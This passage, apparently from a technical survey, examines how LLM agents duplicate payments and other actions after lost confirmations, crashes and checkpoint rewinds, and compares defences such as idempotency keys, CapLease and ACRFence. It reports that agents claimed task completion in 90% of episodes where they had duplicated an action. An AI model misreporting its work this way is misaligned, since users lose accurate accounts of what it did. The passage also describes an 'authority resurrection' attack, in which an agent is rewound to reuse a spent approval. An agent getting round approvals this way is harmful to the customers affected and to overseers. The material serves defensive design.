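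The record of past calls also has to survive a crash, but saving it to disk isn't enough when the action is physical. In an example from Princeton course slides (2022), a cash machine crashes immediately before or after dispensing $100. After the restart, it can't determine whether the money came out.

### How often agents ask again

In the 10,152 runs by Xu and colleagues, which covered 282 high-risk actions, agents asked again for an equivalent action 4,036 times. How often they did so depended on what had gone wrong:

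| Unclear outcome | Equivalent request made again |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The three model families were fairly close, at 36% to 44%.

A repeated request does harm only if something carries it out, and capable agents often check before repeating one. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated episodes of jobs such as charging customers, sending emails and deploying software. When an acknowledgement got lost, the six leading models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked the outcome before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of episodes.

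The 58% counts requests, not completed actions, so this doesn't contradict it. Li had also told the agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 4% to 7% for leading models and from 29% to 51% for weaker ones, across all faults that a lookup could have resolved.

### When a lookup gives the wrong answer

Checking for the payment before retrying doesn't prevent a duplicate if the original request is still in transit. The agent checks Bob's account, sees no payment and sends another. Then the delayed payment arrives, and Bob is paid twice. In Li's tests, the six leading models produced duplicates in 56% of these cases. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%.

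The network can also deliver one request twice. The agent sees an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate. The same six models produced duplicates in 74% of those episodes, with almost no difference in rate between models.

Li proved that checking cannot solve the late-arrival problem unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose an agent sees no payment and waits at most ten minutes before retrying. If the bank never received the original request, the retry is correct. If the original takes an hour to arrive, the account looks the same during those ten minutes, so the agent retries and Bob is paid twice, for a total of $1,000. An agent that never retried would avoid paying twice but would leave Bob unpaid whenever the original was lost.

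Waiting works if the delay is short and the agent's software has been given its upper limit. When every late request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait before checking gave the right number of actions in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait did so in only 84%.

Agents made duplicates less often on services with no lookup (13%) than on services where they could check (about 30%). The leading models usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer, when there was no lookup, but when there was one they trusted its result, which couldn't show a request still in transit.

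Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, moved the check from the model into the software around it. Their program looks up the result after an unclear failure and retries only if the action seems not to have happened. They tested it in 300 simulated runs on two office tasks, all with one small Google model. At the highest fault level, it cut duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The program also attached idempotency keys, so the lookups don't account for all of the improvement.

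Automatic retries can also make duplicate actions more likely. Many programming libraries resend a request after a timeout, before any error reaches the model. When Li added this behaviour, the share of episodes with exactly the right number of actions fell from 72% to 50%.

Users can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In 90% of episodes with a duplicate, the agent stated in its final report that it had completed the task.

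### Idempotency keys

An *idempotency key* is an identifier that lets a service recognise a retry and return the first result without acting again. If the agent's software sends the payment to Bob with the key "A17", the bank saves the key with the receipt. A later request with "A17" gets the same receipt and moves no money. This works whether the original request arrives on time, late, twice or not at all, because every copy has the same key.

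Across the eleven services in the ordinary version of Li's simulation, only two of the actions that could cause duplicates accepted a key. When all of those actions accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% with no change to the agents, which attached keys in 98% of episodes without being told to. None of the 432 late-arrival retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, and from two retries for which the agent made up a new key.

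A model can also choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave three OpenAI models the correct key for an interrupted task and, in some versions, a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the useless key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Of the other 30 decisions, it retried with the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. The study used four short software tasks and wording picked by the researchers, so it can't show how often models make this mistake in practice. The result is still a good reason to have the harness, rather than the model, choose the key.

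Keys also expire. In Liu and colleagues' test, keys were guaranteed to last 24 hours. After that, reusing the key no longer makes a retry safe, so before retrying, the agent needs firm evidence that the original attempt has ended and had no effect.

Even a service that handles keys perfectly can't stop the double payment from the start of this section if T1 and T2 come with different keys, because the bank treats the requests as two different payments. The key has to come from the user's approval, and the issuer has to recognise that both requests rely on the same approval.

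### What CapLease records

CapLease, the design that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps a permanent record of each authorization and treats tokens only as references to it. Three things identify an authorization:

- **The action's identity.** This covers the user, the operation, all its arguments and the resource it affects. For Bob's payment, it includes the $500 and his account.
- **The confirmation event.** This is the particular occasion on which the user agreed. It has its own identifier, tied to the action that the user saw.
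- **The budget.** For Bob's payment, this is one.

In symbols, an authorization is α = (σ, *e*, *b*), where σ is the action's identity, *e* the confirmation event and *b* the budget.

The issuer may create only one record for any combination of σ and *e*. If the agent asks again about the same payment and confirmation, the issuer returns the existing record without adding to the budget.

The record also lists which agent may act, in which session and task, and under which version of the rules. These details restrict the authorization's use but aren't part of its identity. If they were, an agent could get a second payment just by starting a new session.

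A budget of three gives the record three *slots*, each usable for one action. A slot starts as **Issued**, becomes **Prepared** when the agent's software begins the action, and becomes **Committed** when the service confirms the result. The user can revoke a slot only while it is Issued, because after that the request may already have been sent.

### The lost confirmation again

With CapLease, the payment to Bob goes like this:

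1. The user confirms, and the ledger creates a record with one Issued slot.
2. The agent's software asks to start the payment. The ledger moves the slot to Prepared and calculates an idempotency key for it.
3. The bank receives the payment with the key, pays Bob and saves the key. Its confirmation gets lost.
4. The agent asks for permission again. The issuer returns the existing record, whose only slot is Prepared.
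5. The software sends the payment again with the same key.
6. The bank recognises the key and returns the original receipt. The ledger checks that the receipt contains the right key and moves the slot to Committed.

The ledger calculates the key as

*k* = H(ν ∥ *j* ∥ tool)

where H is a hash function, ν is the record's identifier, *j* is the slot's number and ∥ means joining the values together. The model's choice of words doesn't affect the key, and the model can't replace the key with one of its own.

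An agent may pass part of its authorization to a helper. If the user has approved three identical payments and the main agent lets a helper make one, the ledger reserves one slot for the helper and leaves two for the main agent. Without the reservation, each agent could make all three payments, and Bob might get six. The helper's permission can have a narrower scope or an earlier expiry, but it must refer to the same action and confirmation.

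### From the budget to the payment

CapLease aims to guarantee that

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issued slots ≤ budget

An *admission* is the ledger's decision to let a slot move from Issued to Prepared. An *effect* is an actual payment. A different mechanism enforces each part of the chain:

| Limit | What enforces it | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issued slots ≤ budget | One record for each action and confirmation | The issuer creates T2 after the agent has used T1 |
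| Admissions ≤ issued slots | An atomic move from Issued to Prepared | Two workers start the same payment together |
| Effects ≤ admissions | A bank that honours the idempotency key | Recovery repeats a payment that went through |

The ledger can enforce only the first two limits. It usually can't update its own record and the bank's in one step, so a crash can happen between the two updates. If the software crashes after the bank has paid but before the receipt arrives, the slot is still Prepared, just as it would be if the payment request had never been sent. Resending the request is safe only if the bank recognises the key.

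*PACE* (2026), another design with single-use authorization, reduces this uncertainty a little. It writes a dispatch record before it sends a request, so if there is no record after a crash, the request was never sent. If there is a record, the outcome can still be unclear.

If a bank doesn't accept keys, CapLease still limits how many payments the agent's software may start, but after a crash somebody has to decide whether to risk paying twice or risk not paying at all. Software can't solve the cash machine's problem either, unless the machine can count its remaining notes.

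### What the tests covered

Xu and colleagues replayed the 4,036 repeated requests against several designs. Ordinary single-use tokens stopped every attempt to reuse the old token, but the issuer then supplied a fresh one each time. CapLease allowed no fresh tokens and no duplicate effects.

They also compared nine setups on 282 workflows. The next table shows how often each failure occurred:

| Setup | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
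|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CapLease's records only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

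Progent applies rules about which tools an agent may use, PACT tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks authority just before an action. None of them was designed to count uses, so their 100% failure rates in the last two columns are weak evidence of their quality. The rows for a single control are more informative because they show why an operator needs both an authority check, which can't count uses, and CapLease, which can't determine whether an action should have been approved in the first place.

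These workflows were deterministic, following set steps with no model deciding what to do. Every design faced the same events, which makes the comparison fair, but the fixed steps also explain why many results are exactly 0% or 100%. These results show whether a design has a rule for each failure, not how often the failure would happen in use.

In each of 12,000 trials, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process at one of twelve points. No used permission became usable again, and no slot was admitted twice. No action happened twice when the service honoured the key, but a service that ignored keys did produce duplicates after crashes between the effect and the receipt. In another 7,896 tests, with budgets of one, two, five and ten, no actions exceeded the budget, and agents could still use all of it when entitled to. A complete pass through the ledger took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

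### The comparison with SUDP

SUDP's 100% for new tokens needs explaining, because SUDP asks the user to sign every grant. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to let an agent use a password or key without holding it. The agent proposes an action, and the user reviews it and signs a *grant* with a device such as a passkey. A separate program, the *custodian*, checks the signature and carries out the action. Each signature covers a nonce, so nobody can redeem the same grant again.

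A grant in SUDP also has a signed budget, which can be one, a larger number or unlimited. Xu and colleagues say that SUDP allows a second grant from the same confirmation. In Yu and colleagues' protocol, however, a second grant needs a second signature, so the user would see the request to pay Bob again and could refuse it. The result in the table therefore assumes that somebody or something supplies new grants without the user deciding again.

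This assumption is plausible. Yu and colleagues allow another agent to act as the signer, and a program that signs whatever matches an earlier instruction would sign twice. A person might also sign twice if they haven't seen a receipt, the agent says it needs to pay Bob, and nothing on the screen connects this request to the last one. Bob then gets $1,000 with two valid signatures. SUDP made both payments the user signed for, although the user probably wanted only one.

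For the unclear payment, CapLease instead finds the first record and finishes that payment without asking the user again. A SUDP custodian could do the same if it kept a record of unfinished actions and checked new proposals against it. The comparison is a stronger argument for adding such a record to SUDP than for replacing SUDP.

### Why an ordinary ledger did as well

CapLease gives the agent's software a signed document listing the action, budget, expiry time and other limits. Xu and colleagues also built a simpler version, Server Ledger, which keeps this information on a server and gives the software only an authenticated reference to the record, like a booking number.

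The two performed identically, with no failures in any of eleven kinds of test on the 282 actions. The tests included eight workers competing for one slot, a stolen authorization, a replayed confirmation, a crash, and 28,200 races between a withdrawal and the start of an action.

This result was expected, because the two designs use the same records, slots and update rules. A signed budget doesn't change when the agent uses it, so somebody has to check the ledger, whatever form the token takes.

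The signed document can be convenient when different programs propose, approve and carry out an action, because each can read the limits without asking a central server. But the final check is still necessary. A company with a reliable database could get the same replay protection without a new token format by adding a uniqueness rule for each action and confirmation, the three states, and a key for each slot.

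### When are two requests the same?

The uniqueness rule works only if the issuer can detect when two requests describe the same action. An agent might request a transfer of "$500 to Bob" and later request one of "500.00 USD" to Bob's account number. A simple comparison would treat these as different payments.

CapLease therefore uses rules written for each tool to translate requests into a standard form. Xu and colleagues tested these rules on 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs with different effects, drawn from 27 high-risk tools. The rules reduced the share of equivalent pairs that the system treated as different from 13.9% to 0.9%, or from about 45 pairs to three. The system treated none of the pairs with different effects as equivalent.

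A missed match doesn't necessarily lead to a second payment. The confirmation names the action the user saw, so the issuer should refuse to apply it to a request with a different identity. But the agent would then have to ask the user to confirm what looks like a new payment, and a user who thinks the first one failed might agree.

Treating different actions as the same causes the opposite problem. If the rules ignored the invoice number, the agent could pay Bob's first invoice but not the next one for the same amount. CapLease rejects requests that its rules can't interpret clearly, which is safer than guessing but stops some legitimate work. Somebody also has to write and maintain rules for every high-risk tool. And 648 pairs can't cover everything a model might write.

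### Paying Bob twice on purpose

Users sometimes want to repeat an action. If Bob charges $500 a month, the second payment has the same payee and amount as the first, and the system should allow it.

CapLease distinguishes the two by their confirmations. When the user approves February's payment, the approval gets a new identifier, so the issuer creates a new record with a new budget. The user could also approve twelve payments at once, with a budget of twelve.

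A single-use token can still let an action happen twice if the approval window creates a new identifier for every click. Suppose a user clicks "Approve", sees an error and clicks again on the same request. The window would produce two authorizations for one decision, and the ledger would allow two payments without breaking any of its rules. To prevent this, both clicks must produce the same identifier. Xu and colleagues assume that they do, but developers would have to test it with double clicks, reloaded pages and prompts that appear on two devices.

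The scheme works less well for standing rules. A user who has chosen "always allow payments to Bob" never confirms a particular payment, and the rule sets no limit on the number of payments. The harness could create a separate event each time an invoice arrives and allow one payment per event, but then the harness, rather than the user, determines what counts as a new payment.

### Wrong labels and an old ledger

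CapLease relies on accurate tool descriptions and accurate records of where each instruction came from. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when this information is wrong, using 9,584 security cases. When the information was correct, no case led to an unsafe action. The share that did rose to 97.1% when they labelled tools that change things as read-only, 94.1% when they labelled outside text as coming from the user, and 1.5% when they left out a company policy.

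Signing the descriptions prevents an attacker from altering them later. In a test on 74 tool descriptions from AgentDojo, signing blocked all 27 attempts to relabel a high-risk tool as harmless, and none were blocked without it. But signing doesn't correct a description that was wrong from the start. If a developer adds a payment tool and forgets to mark it as high-risk, the ledger offers no protection.

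The ledger must never return to an earlier state. If an operator restores it from last night's backup after a disk failure, Bob's slot would change from Committed back to Issued, and the agent could use it again. CapLease assumes that this can't happen, so an operator needs protection against rollback, such as the hardware counters used for protected modules. Restoring only the agent is less of a problem, because the ledger is a separate system and isn't rolled back with it.

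### Unfinished work after a refusal

An agent that gets a refusal may give up on the whole task. Xu and colleagues measured this on 100 tasks that included an attack. When the system simply refused, agents safely completed 9 of the tasks. When it gave the reason in a standard form, they completed 37, and when it also used the reason to guide a new plan, they completed 55.

The remaining 45 tasks stayed unfinished. If the refusal message is only "not authorised", the agent can't tell whether the payment is forbidden or has already gone through. It should stop or ask the user if the payment is forbidden, but collect the receipt and carry on if the payment has gone through. The ledger has the information to distinguish these cases, so the harness can pass the slot's state to the model along with the refusal.

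## What happens to used permissions when an agent is rewound or restarted?

After a crash or rewind, an agent without a separate ledger like CapLease's may have only its checkpoint to rely on, and the checkpoint can restore a permission the agent has already used. There is little research on this problem. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered provide any way to roll an agent back.

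### What a checkpoint restores

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpoint systems and sorted them by how much each one saves:

| What the checkpoint covers | Examples | What goes back | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's progress | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, variables, finished and pending steps | Files, running programs, outside services |
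| Project files | Hermes, Cline | Files in the project, sometimes with part of the conversation | Running programs, files elsewhere, outside services |
| The whole sandbox | E2B | Files, memory, running programs | Outside services |

LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents, Hermes and Cline are finished agents, and E2B runs agents inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Restoring a checkpoint in any of them may bring back a token the agent had received, because the token is usually stored in the conversation, a variable or a file. Restoring a checkpoint can't undo a payment or a deletion at an outside service. It also can't change a bank's list of used tokens, so the bank can still detect reuse.

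Claude Code saves a checkpoint whenever the user sends a prompt, and the user can restore the conversation, the code or both. According to Anthropic, restoring the code undoes edits that Claude made with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), another framework, can rewind a session to an earlier request. *Rewind sessions for agents* explains that the later requests stay in the session's log, but the framework leaves them out of the model's next prompt. If the agent made a payment during one of those requests, the prompt therefore omits it, even though the log still records it.

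For the $500 payment to Bob, a rewind has this effect:

| | Before the payment | After the payment | After the rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's record | Approved, not paid | Paid | Approved, not paid |
| Token in the agent's state | Unused | Used | Looks unused |
| Bank's ledger | No payment | $500 paid | $500 paid |
| Bank's list of used tokens, if it keeps one | Empty | Contains the token | Contains the token |

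### Why a retry looks like a new request

A bank that identifies retries by their reference numbers may not recognise a retry from a rewound agent, because the model writes the request from scratch and may give it a different number.

In the example from Zheng and colleagues, the agent generates a random reference for Bob's transfer. The harness saved the checkpoint before that reference existed, so the restored agent has no copy of it and generates another. The bank's duplicate check works as designed but finds no match, so the bank pays Bob a second $500.

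Developers can set a model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. This doesn't reliably solve the problem, because rounding differences in the chips that run the model can still lead to different text.

The agent may also choose different actions, not just different wording. Wu and colleagues restored agents to a checkpoint and ran the remaining work three more times. In 67.7% of cases, the agent acted differently in a way they counted as security-relevant. They included anything that could change the outcome of the task, so many of these differences have nothing to do with permissions. Agents diverged more when the restored state left the next step open, for example by not specifying whether to test a change before or after making another.

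### Action replay and authority resurrection

Zheng and colleagues, who propose a defence called ACRFence, distinguish two failures. In *action replay*, the agent repeats an action, such as Bob's second payment, because its restored state comes from before the action. In *authority resurrection*, a single-use token that the agent has already used reappears in its restored state, and the agent uses it again.

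In their example of authority resurrection, a company deletes a customer's data on request. A manager approves deleting Alice's data, and the agent deletes it. An employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and has it delete another customer's data with the same token. The approval log shows that the manager agreed to delete Alice's data, so nobody will notice the other deletion without comparing that log with the record of what the agent did.

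This works only if the service doesn't record that the agent has used the token and doesn't compare the customer's name with the one the manager approved. Adding the name to the token would protect the other customer, but only a record of use would also stop the agent from repeating an action on Alice's account.

Zheng and colleagues tested the two failures with Qwen3-32B, an open model, running in Claude Code. They simulated the outside services (a bank, a cloud provider and an approval service). Each checkpoint came after the agent verified the request and before it acted.

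| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Action with a restore | Duplicated in 10 of 10 runs |
| Action without a restore | Duplicated in 0 of 10 runs |
| Used token, service that checks only the signature | Accepted in 2 of 2 attempts |
| Used token, service that records use | Rejected every time |

The samples are tiny, but the setup explains why the results are so uniform. A restored agent had an unfinished task and no record of having done it, and the simulated bank recognised duplicates only by a reference that the model chose. An agent that was never restored had no reason to act twice. The token results depend almost entirely on the service's rules rather than on the model. So the tests show that both failures can happen and which record prevents the second failure, but not how often either happens in real use.

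A more capable model might not help much. The leading models in Li's tests avoided most duplicates by checking the outcome before retrying, but they knew a confirmation was missing, while a rewound agent may have no sign that anything happened.

### Tests on more frameworks

Wu and colleagues ran a much larger study, using 347 tasks from two benchmarks on LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B. The model was DeepSeek-v4. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each of the 1,735 runs and looked for five problems:

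| Problem after the restore | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent took a different course | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint left out something from the agent's own system | 67.2% |
| The restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| Something outside had changed since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
| The agent had forgotten a lasting outside effect | 2.3% |

The last row is the closest to paying Bob twice. Its rate is low because most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few had a lasting effect on an outside service. An agent that makes payments all day would probably have a much higher rate. Wu and colleagues showed separately that a payment agent built on LangGraph could pay twice on one approval.

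The 28.2% also matters for approvals. Every case came from Hermes or Cline, which can restore files without rewinding the whole conversation to the same point. The conversation may then still show that the code passed a security check, even though the files are back to a version from before the check. The result is genuine but applies to different code, so the harness should discard such results after a restore and rerun the check.

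E2B saves the whole sandbox at once, so it had neither this problem nor missing internal state. But its snapshots can't cover what happens outside the sandbox, and in 55 of its 347 runs, something outside it had changed since the checkpoint.

Vague wording in the saved state adds to this. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when the agent read them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". A restored note that approves "the current version" may appear to cover a version the user never saw. Wu and colleagues recommend saving the exact time, version or object.

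Saving the checkpoint at a different moment doesn't solve the problem of forgotten effects, but only changes the kind of error. If the agent pays Bob and crashes before saving its progress, the payment goes unrecorded and the restored agent pays again. If it saves first and crashes before paying, it leaves a record of a payment that never happened, and Bob gets nothing. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Acting first led to errors in 90 workflows, and saving first in 93. These rates are high because the researchers placed every failure at the worst moment, but they show that neither order prevents errors.

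### What has changed since the survey

Zheng and colleagues' survey of 12 frameworks, from March 2026, lists at least 45 reports of repeated or leftover actions. It found no framework that guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Later documentation and tests give a mixed picture for five of them:

| Framework | Entry in the survey | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Tools run again on resume | Still the case |
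| Google ADK | Rewinding leaves outside services unchanged | Still the case |
| CrewAI | Work runs twice and emails go out again | Version 1.15.2 still repeats completed work after a restore |
| Claude Code | A tool runs again after approval | The checkpoint documentation doesn't mention this fault |
| OpenClaw | Repeated processing of webhooks | Fixed in version 2026.2.25 |

LangGraph builds an agent as a series of steps called *nodes*. LangChain, the company behind it, says a node that pauses for approval later restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs twice. It tells developers to put actions with lasting effects after the pause or make them safe to repeat. One of LangGraph's maintainers confirmed the problem and described it as hard to fix with the current architecture.

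Google likewise leaves it to developers to restore any outside system that a tool has changed. It also advises against rewinding a session that is still active, because ADK doesn't save all of a session's changes in one atomic step.

The CrewAI result comes from *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), which tested five frameworks with fixed sequences of operations and no language model. CrewAI is documented to resume without repeating completed work, but version 1.15.2 repeated it. LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat recorded work after a pause for approval, but did after Khan killed the process. No two frameworks behaved alike, so a developer who moves a payment agent from one to another can lose a protection without an error message.

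Some faults do get fixed. Khan reports that two LangGraph problems introduced in the 1.1 versions were gone by 1.2.9.

### Restored backups and withdrawn approvals

Restoring a service from a backup can erase its record of used permissions, just as rewinding an agent can erase its memory of using them. HashiCorp Vault stores passwords, keys and tokens for other software. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 report from a Vault user about a single-use token that somebody had used to create a snapshot, a backup of Vault's database. After a restore from that snapshot, the token was back in the database and nobody could revoke it. HashiCorp says a restore overwrites the current state with the snapshot's data, so Vault also loses any record made after the snapshot that a token was used or revoked.

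Knox, a login gateway in Cloudera's data software, does something similar by design. Cloudera's *Notices after completing backup and restore for Knox* tells administrators that OAuth tokens revoked since the backup will work again after a restore, and that disabled ones will count as enabled. An administrator would have to find these tokens and revoke them again. Knox is stricter with JSON Web Tokens and single sign-on tokens. A restore invalidates those that users already hold, so users have to get new ones. This is less convenient but safer, because the restored system has no record of tokens revoked after the backup.

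The rebuild flaw in Jenkins, the tool for building software, came from a missing check rather than lost records. When a user with permission to start builds reran an earlier build, one of Jenkins's plugins didn't check whether the build's script was still approved (Jenkins, 2024). The flaw, CVE-2024-52550, didn't affect scripts that administrators had never approved. The corrected plugin refuses to rebuild a project whose main script is unapproved.

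A second Jenkins plugin had the same gap when users restarted a build partway through, and it needed its own fix. Each of an agent's retry, resume and rewind functions likewise needs to check the current approval before repeating an action.

### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies could limit the damage from a rewind:

| Remedy | Second payment to Bob | Used approval for another customer | What it depends on |
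|---|---|---|---|
| Record of used tokens at the service | Stops it if the agent presents the same token | Stops it | The record never goes back |
| Request key that survives the rewind | Stops it | Doesn't address it | The service honours the key |
| New approval after the rewind | Stops it if the user refuses | Stops it if the user refuses | The user knows what has already happened |
| ACRFence | Returns the earlier result | Blocks it | A model compares the requests correctly |

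Keeping **records of use** is the only remedy in the table that Zheng and colleagues tested, and it worked. The record has to be outside the agent's checkpoint, and it needs its own protection against rollback, such as Memoir or ROTE.

The service also has to mark the approval as used before the action starts. Khan had several processes resume the same paused approval at once, as might happen if two servers both tried to recover a task. In 36 of 40 test setups, every process carried out the action. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before any step runs. It let one process through and refused the rest. The fix is an optional addition, and Khan hadn't yet published the code when the paper appeared.

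A request key prevents a second payment only if the restored agent uses the same key. The harness can ensure this by creating the key before it saves the checkpoint or, as CapLease does, by calculating it from the approval. LangChain advises developers to put actions with lasting effects and anything random inside *tasks*, whose results LangGraph records. Since Khan found that LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated work it had already recorded after a crash, developers should test whether their keys stay the same after a killed process as well as after an ordinary pause.

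After a rewind, LangGraph asks again for any approval that came after the checkpoint, according to LangChain's *use time travel*. It doesn't rerun the steps before the checkpoint, so a rewind to just after the manager's approval would restore that approval without asking the manager again. To prevent authority resurrection, a harness would have to ask for a new approval after any rewind, even if the checkpoint already contains one.

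The agent must also act on the new answer. When Khan sent LangGraph 1.2.9 a second answer for a checkpoint that already had one, LangGraph saved the new answer but acted on the old one. This happened in every version Khan tested, going back to 1.0.5. If the manager had approved the first time and refused the second, the refusal would have had no effect. Khan fixed this with a filter that detects when the caller wants a new branch. Newer versions have come out since, so developers should check how their installed version behaves.

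The prompt should also show the earlier payment, so that the user doesn't approve it twice by mistake. The harness has to get this information from the bank or from a log outside the checkpoint.

LangChain also describes a way to keep the approval out of the checkpoint. The agent submits the job to a separate approval system and saves only the job's identifier. When the agent resumes, it checks the job's current status in that system. Any change to the request needs a new job. If somebody rewinds the agent to before it submitted the job, it may submit another, but that job would need its own approval.

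**ACRFence.** The design by Zheng and colleagues is meant for cases where the outside service can't recognise a repeated request. A program between the agent and its tools records every call that can't be undone, along with the result. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with this record, and the program responds in one of three ways:

- If the request means the same as the old one, it returns the old result without acting again. A new reference number doesn't matter, but a new amount or payee does.
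- If the request means something different, it blocks the call, shows the earlier one and requires an explicit *fork*, which is a decision to start a new branch of work.
- If the request reuses a spent credential, it informs the agent before the call goes out.

With a model, developers don't have to write comparison rules for every tool, as they do with CapLease. But the model could mistake a retry for a new request, and a user who then agrees to the fork would pay Bob twice. An attacker might also word a request so that the model misjudges it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They haven't built ACRFence, so there are no measurements of its accuracy, its delay or the number of calls it would block by mistake.

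Even a perfect comparison can't show whether the user wants the same action twice. Suppose a user rewinds the agent and asks it to pay Bob $500, intending a second payment. ACRFence would find a matching request and return the old receipt without making the second payment.

Khan proved that no design can always handle both retries and deliberate repeats correctly if the request contains nothing to distinguish them. The two requests are identical, so the system has to treat them alike, and one response will be wrong. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the chance of handling a retry correctly and the chance of handling a repeat correctly can't add up to more than 100%. The caller can solve this by marking which one it wants. ACRFence already gives each fork a new branch identifier that could serve as this mark, but the proposal requires a fork only when the requests differ. It would also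 need to let the user declare a fork when the requests are identical.
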